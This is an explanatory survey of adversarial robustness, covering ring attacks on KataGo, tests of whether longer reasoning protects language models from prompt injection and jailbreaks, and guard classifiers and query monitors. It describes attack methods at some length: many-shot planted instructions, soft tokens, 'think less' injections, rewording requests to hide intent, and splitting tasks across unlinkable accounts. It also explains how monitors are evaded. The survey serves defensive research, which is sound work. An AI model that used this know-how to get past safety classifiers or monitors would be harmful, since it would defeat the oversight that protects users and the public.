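Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo and usually found another version of the ring that worked.

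The adversary from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search that a recent KataGo network needs to be superhuman. An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Combining this defence with a moderate amount of search therefore worked well against the second adversary but not the first. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the training could cover.

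The defence also reduced ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo network beat the final defended one in 66% of games.

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this design caused the weakness by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans.

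The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Most of the adversary's 2,632 GPU-days in the table came from the earlier attack on KataGo. Using a transformer therefore does not remove the weakness by itself. But this transformer was trained with less than 3% of the compute used for the original KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

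### Go programs since 2024

Later designs may resist known attacks better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the ring adversary, attacks had an estimated 23.9% chance of succeeding against ResTNet, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. ResTNet was also the stronger player. But the attacks in those games were developed against KataGo, and KataGo's own defences also worked against old attacks but failed once an adversary was trained against them.

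KataGo gained a transformer-based network in August 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play at about the same speed and fewer errors in complicated fights. Fewer such errors could help against ring attacks, but the announcement includes no results against adversaries.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures how well a program does against opponents trying to play well. The ring adversary plays badly enough that human amateurs beat it easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs, so no single scale of strength can rank all three.

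Two results with human players show how far apart average and worst-case strength can be. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). He had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game he avoided fights and secured territory, which is ordinary good play. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team had learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot, despite giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The versions and settings of KataGo differed, but a human professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone.

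The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. A person could therefore transfer the attack to another program much better than the adversary could. Other players have also used the attack against FineArt, a closed program owned by Tencent.

KataGo trains by playing against itself, so it practises only the positions that its own style of play produces, and these rarely include large rings. Self-play was expected to make it hard to exploit, since any weakness should give its opponent a way to win. An idealised form of self-play does lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in a real program, more training of the same kind mostly improves play in positions that are already familiar. Search has a related limit because it relies on the same network to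 choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions.

The Go results may overstate the danger for other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. The programs tested all learned in similar ways. Other training methods, such as those behind strong poker and Stratego programs, are designed more directly to find strategies that are hard to exploit. The adversary also trained by playing about a million games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and the operator of a live service might notice or prevent such training.

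In other respects, Go is easier to defend than most applications. Its rules are exact, so a search that reaches the capture of a ring of stones registers the loss with certainty. A language model that reasons for longer before answering usually has no exact rules to check its conclusions against.

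## Does longer reasoning protect a language model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are made of tokens, like the answer, and the network runs once for every token. By the usual estimate of two FLOPs per weight per token, a model with 32 billion weights uses about $10^{15}$ FLOPs to write 16,000 tokens of reasoning, even if its answer is short. A provider can change the amount of reasoning from one query to the next.

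In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation protects against attack, using the company's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They had the models reason for longer, as a user might for a hard maths problem, without adversarial training on the test tasks. Adversarial training requires the defender to choose the attacks in advance and often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Larger models gain little reliable robustness without safety training, so a benefit from reasoning alone would be unusual.

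### Arithmetic with planted instructions

In the main experiments, each prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and then solve a maths problem. The attacker could write anything between the tags except the closing tag, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. The rule to ignore the tagged text is unambiguous, and anyone can check whether the attack worked.

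Zaremba and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on these problems. The first, a many-shot attack, fills the available space with examples of problems answered in the way the attacker wants, because language models tend to continue a pattern. In the second, another language model writes an attack, receives a description of how the target responded, and tries again up to 25 times. The third, a white-box attack, replaces words with "soft tokens", arbitrary lists of numbers that the attacker tunes by following the gradient. Outsiders cannot send soft tokens to a commercial system, but this attack is a severe test.

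The many-shot attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the rate rose before it fell, probably because a model that reasons very little cannot carry out the attacker's instruction to multiply by seven.

A published sample of the model's reasoning shows how extra steps can help. The prompt contained 22 planted examples with the answer 42, followed by the real question, 66 × 53. The reasoning first covered whether to follow the pattern and answer 42. The model then identified the examples as text between the tags, calculated the product and answered 3,498.

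Longer reasoning also helped against soft tokens in nearly all tests, but attacks with enough of these tokens still worked well at the highest level of reasoning tried. The defence was weakest when the maths problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

The results for the attacking language model are harder to interpret. Zaremba and colleagues plotted the attacker's success against the total reasoning the target did until the attacker succeeded or ran out of attempts. Because the count stops when an attack succeeds, successful attacks would tend to show less total reasoning even if reasoning gave no protection.

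In a more realistic test, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted commands to output a particular word instead. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings. The rate also approached zero when the model read several search results and the attacker had planted commands in the last one.

### Requests that leave room for argument

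The results were less clear when the attacker was a user seeking harmful content. Rules about such content have to cover borderline cases, and the same information can serve both good and bad purposes.

More reasoning helped against a fixed set of known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 jailbreaks with 60 forbidden requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

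An attacking language model that could freely reword requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. In one case it turned a request for help with concealing a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. In a separate test with many-shot attacks, putting requests into the past tense raised the highest success rate from under 5% to about 25%, and more reasoning did not seem to protect the model.

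Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of this to the scoring. The automatic grader compared each response with the original harmful request, but the target model saw only the reworded one, which its rules may have allowed it to answer. That explanation is reasonable for the privacy example. It also means the test cannot show whether longer reasoning would stop an attacker who collects harmful information through a series of innocent-looking questions.

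A test with human attackers avoided some of these problems. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and human experts judged the results. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
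|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the attacker's work compared with the lowest, but the testers still found all 20 prompts they wanted. Success rates for reused prompts have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the top three levels may not differ on that measure.

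### Four conditions for success

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as its user's instructions and the text of a web page.
2. Someone has written rules that settle what it may do and which instructions take priority.
3. It knows those rules, either from training or because the prompt contains them.
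4. It can apply them to inputs unlike those in its training.

Their experiments test only the fourth condition. They compare the model to a judge and the rules to the law. More time can help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it does not close a loophole. In the arithmetic test, the tags and the instruction to ignore the text between them already met the other three conditions.

An attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. In the study's "think less" attack, the attacker plants text meant to make the model cut its reasoning short. This worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview. A provider can watch for the attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

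At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the most reasoning than on inputs with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues think the models had become stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might also provoke just to increase the provider's costs. A higher setting helps on average, but a provider cannot assume an answer is safe just because the model reasoned for a long time.

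### The same test on open models

OpenAI did not explain exactly how it controlled the amount of reasoning, and its models were closed to outsiders. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached the budget, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. If it stopped sooner, they added the word "Wait" so it would continue.

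They first judged only the final answers, as if the reasoning were hidden from the attacker. In the prompt-injection test, each input contained a main instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction planted in it. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In a second test, users tried to extract a secret key from the model's instructions, and QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%.

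These gains again depended on clear rules. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the injection test to the prompt telling the model not to follow any instructions in the data. The protection also took a lot of computation. Even with 160 times as much reasoning, planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time, and none of the attacks was designed to counter the reasoning.

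Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning budget. A model that already refuses nearly all such requests has little room to improve. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that, in tests from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of plainly forbidden requests in its standard mode and 99.06% with extended reasoning, so failures fell from 1.55% to 0.94%. These tests used single direct requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks.

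### When attackers can see the reasoning

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, counting a failure whenever the reasoning contained something the attacker wanted. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to attempts to extract secrets fell by about 60 percentage points. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models.

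A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of being a bad one, such as part of a secret, whatever came before it. The chance that all of $L$ tokens are harmless is then at most $(1-p)^L$. The chance $P$ that at least one of them is bad is therefore

$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, this gives 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

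Part of this argument holds for any model. Extending a text keeps every token already in it, so the chance that it contains a bad token cannot fall as it grows. But the chance approaches 100% only if the risk per token never drops towards zero, and a model that has recognised a planted instruction may not return to it. If the risk began at 0.0001 per token and halved every 1,000 tokens, the total chance would never exceed about 13%. The experiment may also have increased the risk by adding "Wait", which forces a model to reconsider a question it had already settled.

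Whether a bad token does any harm depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Prompt injection.** The attacker usually wants to change the final answer or action. A planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm, and a model may have to mention it in order to reject it, as o1 did with the answer 42.
- **Secrets.** If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out.
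- **Harmful requests.** Visible reasoning may contain usable instructions although the model goes on to refuse.

The largest decline, from 90% to below 20%, is therefore weak evidence about successful prompt injections. The smaller declines for secrets and harmful requests matter more in practice.

A centralised provider can avoid much of the danger by hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly did in 2025. However, participants in a public competition exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

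Hidden reasoning can also cause harm directly if the model can use tools while it reasons. Once a model has sent an email or deleted a file, further reasoning can't undo it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls in their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted calls fell from 100% with 100 reasoning tokens to about 87% with 8,000. The tools were imaginary and the models weren't trained to use them this way, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real agent.

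### Reasoning about attacked images

In their image tests, Zaremba and colleagues used a version of o1 that accepts pictures. One set, Attack-Bard, contains 200 photographs altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard chatbot, so using them on o1 was a transfer attack. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% at the lowest level of reasoning to 39% at the highest. More reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so part of this fall may have come from better recognition in general.

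McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning cannot recover information that the model lost when it read the picture. To test this, they had several models describe attacked photographs, then gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to name the subject. One photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, a model with no adversarial training, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude answered "seashore", both with little reasoning and with a lot. A robustly trained model described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given this description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

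McDonald and colleagues developed the idea into the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which predicts that extra inference compute helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training should therefore make later reasoning more useful, because it makes attacked images more familiar to the model.

One experiment compared three related models on Attack-Bard. Each model chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the picture in a short passage of reasoning.

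| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures, without → with reasoning | Attacked pictures, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder only, at 2/255 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder and later training, at 8/255 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 percentage points for the ordinary model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the most robust. This order fits the hypothesis, but with only 200 pictures, differences of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. McDonald and colleagues stress that only the 9.5- and 11-point gains are statistically significant at their chosen level, but that does not show the gains differ from one another.

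The table shows the value of adversarial training much more clearly. The most robust model labelled 62% of the attacked pictures correctly without reasoning, while the ordinary model labelled 44.5% correctly even with it. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 10 points. Reasoning raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 5 points for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, two much larger models without known adversarial training, so size did not provide the same benefit.

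The three models differed more in a white-box test. McDonald and colleagues asked each model about the shape, colour or texture of an object in a picture, and told it to trust a correct written description if the two seemed to conflict. They then repeated the description up to five times, a crude way to use more compute on the input instead of on reasoning. At a budget of 64/255, the repetition raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the ordinary model from 6.2 to 7.4, the lightly trained one from 6.7 to 9.2 and the most robust from 25.4 to 63.2.

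This is good evidence that the three models respond differently to extra compute, but weaker evidence that extra compute protects them. The attack ran for only 100 steps, while evaluations of image classifiers often use several hundred. Defences are conventionally judged against the strongest known attack, and by that standard a delay of 40 steps is little protection.

The most direct test used a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Thousands of tokens of reasoning added little robustness on Attack-Bard until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, after which longer reasoning clearly helped. This took only 4,500 training steps of 24 images each, on one machine with four H100 chips. One attacked photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which ended with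 the conclusion that it was absent and led to a wrong answer. After the training, the snout came up 28 times and the answer was right.

More adversarial training did not always make reasoning more useful. Some versions of InternVL became more accurate on attacked pictures before any reasoning, but less accurate on unaltered ones. They then gained less from long reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the possible benefit. A provider may need some adversarial training before reasoning helps, but beyond that, each may partly replace the other. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and nobody has shown the same effect in a leading commercial model.

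### Prompt injection with and without reasoning in 2026

System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, provide evidence on more recent systems. Anthropic's are especially useful because several compare the same model with and without "extended thinking", the company's name for longer reasoning. These comparisons use prompt injections against agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. Many of the attacks come from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan.

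In February 2026, Anthropic published such comparisons for Claude Opus 4.6 and two earlier models. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, first with extended reasoning and then without it. All figures are for models without the additional safeguards against prompt injection that Anthropic uses in its products.

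| Model | Coding | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | – | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.5% / 16.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | – | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | – | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% / 3.6% | 90.9% / 84.9% | 0.2% / 3.6% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% / 0.15% | 19.5% / 40.3% | 2.3% / 4.9% | – |

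Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning in nine of the fifteen comparisons, more often in five, and equally often in one. The tests changed between the two system cards, so only the two figures within a cell are directly comparable.

In two further tests, attacks succeeded more often when the model used reasoning. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 19 scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 14.8% without it. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses and could not explain the difference. It said that reasoning had made previous Claude models more robust, but its own figures for Sonnet 4.5 had already shown reasoning making that model less robust in computer use and browsing. In July, Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning and 17.8% without it.

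Reasoning seemed to make little difference for Opus 5 in the same July report, where 3.7% of browser attacks succeeded with it and 4.3% without it. That comparison may be meaningless, because Gray Swan later discovered that the software now switched reasoning on by default, so runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in its coding and computer-use tests had used it. The September figures in the table use the correct settings, but Anthropic did not publish a corrected browser comparison.

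Even the corrected figures need care. In computer use, 5 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning and 100 without. But the attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and attacks succeeded in one of these with reasoning and four without, so the result depends on very few cases. In coding, the figures for Opus 5 partly measure the older Opus 4.8, because another safeguard sent it many of Opus 5's requests, including 57% of those answered in the test with the earlier attacker.

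Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison in coding because it answered all of its own requests in the test with the earlier attacker. Against the stronger attacker, reasoning cut the success rate per attempt from 40.3% to 19.5%. But it helped much less when the attacker could keep trying. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios with reasoning, compared with all 40 without it.

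The 2025 pattern holds only in part. Reasoning often helps against prompt injection, but it does not reliably push attack success towards zero, and in some tests the model did worse with it. One likely reason is that real agents rarely have a rule as simple as ignoring everything between two tags. A coding agent has to read files written by other people and follow some of the instructions in them, such as how to run a test. It may not meet the first of the four conditions, which is being able to tell which instructions are legitimate. The system cards also compare only reasoning on with reasoning off, so they cannot show what happens as a model reasons for longer.

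Differences between models were often much larger than the effect of reasoning. With reasoning turned off in both models, browser attacks succeeded on 5.1% of attempts against Opus 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.6. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, where every model used extended reasoning, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% against most other developers' models. Some safeguards may have differed too, but extended reasoning does not by itself make an agent hard to attack.

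Such comparisons may become rarer. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 only with reasoning, because users of its programming interface can no longer switch it off.

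## What can a central provider do that a single device cannot?

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can screen the traffic with a guard classifier that users cannot remove. Someone with a copy of the model on their own computer can run it without the guard.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guard classifiers that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. Here the subject was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a person without training would need many correct answers in a row.

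Anthropic trained the classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is not. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, partly with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model invents further attacks.
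4. Language models train on the results, together with a pool of harmless conversations, until they can tell the two kinds apart.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete response will be harmful, so it can stop the response mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, staff change the constitution and repeat the process.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got its guarded model to answer ten test questions. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six.

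A defence that often fails can still hinder an attacker who needs help with every step of a long process. If the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and the process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer for every step is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration, because real steps are not independent or equally hard, and partial answers also help the attacker.

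The version that people attacked was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built classifiers from a smaller model and tested them with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic, the new classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore spent on the earlier version, not on the one with these moderate increases in refusals and compute. Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty programme had produced one.

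The classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than the main model's own safety training did. On a sample of prompts from the human testing, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Extra compute also helped here, since among classifiers of five sizes trained on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

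### Screening in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text. Others got the main model to answer in disguised terms, which the output classifier could miss because it never saw the prompt. Such tricks also make the main model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

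Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query, but the new classifier needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce this, Anthropic added a cheap first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The average added cost is

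$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages as shares of the main model's compute, and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. Suppose the first stage costs 0.1% and the second costs 50% on 5% of the traffic. Together they add 0.1% + 2.5%, or 2.6%, while running the second stage on everything would add 50%.

The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it sends suspicious exchanges for a closer look instead of refusing them. But it must not miss many attacks, since the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first flags. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second stops 98% of those, together they stop 93%.

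An attacker can also raise $f$ on purpose. *GateDrain* (2026) studies a related system, in which a small model on a device sends inputs it is unsure about to a larger model in a data centre. Attacks designed to trigger this handoff sent at least 99.8% of altered inputs to the larger model, even when the device cleaned them first. If 10% of the traffic in the example above came from such an attacker, $f$ would rise from 5% to 14.5% and the added computation from 2.6% to about 7.4%. A provider can limit this by capping second-stage work, but then it has to refuse some traffic or screen it less.

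Anthropic's first two-stage system fits the formula well. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The first stage should therefore account for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.1), or 77%, of the total compute, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

Since the first stage now accounted for most of the computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. A probe is a simple formula that computes a harmfulness score from the main model's internal values as the model generates text. The main model has already computed these values, so the probe only multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. They calculate that this takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

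A single odd token can make the probe's score jump, so the final system averages the score over recent tokens. If the average is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and classifier together caught more attacks than two separate classifiers did, because the two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's did with a classifier's. Panels of similar language models gain little from voting because their judgements agree so closely.

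### Less compute and fewer weaknesses

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Compute for screening (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
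|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the compute used by the first-generation screen, which added 23.7% to the main model's compute. The new screen therefore adds about 0.8%, consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

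Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that system was about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. All these rates are low because attacks are rare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that monitors are judged by the share of attacks they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms, since a provider can accept blocking only a small fraction of harmless traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 were an attack, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would block 50 harmless exchanges for every attack.

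Compute for screening fell by a factor of almost 30, and measured robustness rose. The evidence for the rise is weaker, because the testers found few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The test questions, the rewards and the guarded model also changed between rounds.

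Better design explains most of the improvement. The classifiers became more robust because they processed the prompt and response together and used the main model's internal values. A newer classifier model and better software, on their own, cut the exchange classifier's compute use to a third. With a fixed design, using more compute to run a larger classifier still catches more attacks, but Anthropic gained more from choosing the classifier's inputs and when to run it.

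### Tests by outsiders

Expert testers outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though Cunningham and colleagues write that this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that human testers had found only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers in over 3,700 hours. The automated attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help.

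Later safeguards have held up better against simpler attacks. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
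|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last column gives the average cost with FAR.AI's own tools. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound because nobody found a jailbreak from which to calculate an average (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The test left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so it was easier to withstand than the institute's.

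All four models run on their providers' servers, and two of them broke easily. Running a model centrally makes strong screening possible, but the provider still has to build it. Timm and colleagues think methods other companies already use could have prevented the failures, and recommend several independent layers of screening.

### Hidden weights

A central provider can keep its model's weights secret. This matters for language models because an attacker who can change the weights can remove the safety training. Davies reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Open and closed models often come from different developers with different safeguards, so the difference may not be due to secrecy alone.

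Secrecy protects image classifiers much less, because a transfer attack does not need the target's weights. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) reports that recent transfer attacks succeed almost every time against undefended models.

A provider can also hide the model's confidence scores and return only its answers. This blocks attacks that estimate the gradient from the scores, but other attacks need only the answers. These often take thousands of queries, sometimes tens of thousands, to find a single adversarial image. Most of those queries resemble one another, so the provider can look for groups of similar queries.

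### Watching for repeated queries

A provider that sees all traffic can search it for runs of similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed the idea and found that it easily detected the best attacks of the time. The first version kept a separate record for each account, and *Blacklight* (2020) points out that attackers can get around this by using several accounts. Blacklight instead compares each new picture with a record of everyone's recent queries. It reduces pictures to short codes so that the comparison takes little computation, and in its first tests no attack succeeded.

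Each time a detector rejects a query, the attacker learns something about how similar two queries may be. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information to keep their queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Their best adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against four active detectors, including Blacklight, on several image datasets.

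A newer detector, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), withstands that attack. It first looks for similar pictures, then checks how the classifier's confidence scores change from one query to the next. The second check helps distinguish an attacker, who chooses each picture in response to the previous score, from a harmless source of similar pictures, such as a security camera. The system detected up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for the best earlier detectors. A false-alarm rate of 6% is still far too high for a busy service that blocks users automatically. That attack was also designed for older detectors, and one tailored to the new method might do better.

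Lee and colleagues also show how saving computation can weaken a detector. Comparing every part of every picture exactly would take too long, so detectors use a quick approximation. An attacker can make very similar pictures that the approximation fails to match, which was enough to get past Blacklight. Lee and colleagues fixed the problem by using secret random numbers in the approximation, which takes hardly any extra computation.

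For language models, the equivalent problem is a harmful task that an attacker splits into innocent-looking requests. A monitor that examines requests from many conversations together can catch some of them, but *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that such attacks often still succeed.

Such monitoring also has a mathematical limit. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who uses accounts that the provider cannot connect and combines the answers elsewhere. The paper assumes a defender with every advantage, including a complete record of all requests, exact knowledge of what each answer could contribute, and unlimited computing power.

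Even this defender has trouble if harmless users ask for the same things from new accounts, because it cannot tell the two groups apart. A rule that blocks 1% of those harmless requests also blocks about 1% of the attacker's. The average task in the experiments had four parts, so all four would get through about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If harmless users keep recognisable accounts, the provider can protect itself by distrusting new ones. This protection disappears once the attacker can retry and learn from what the provider blocks.

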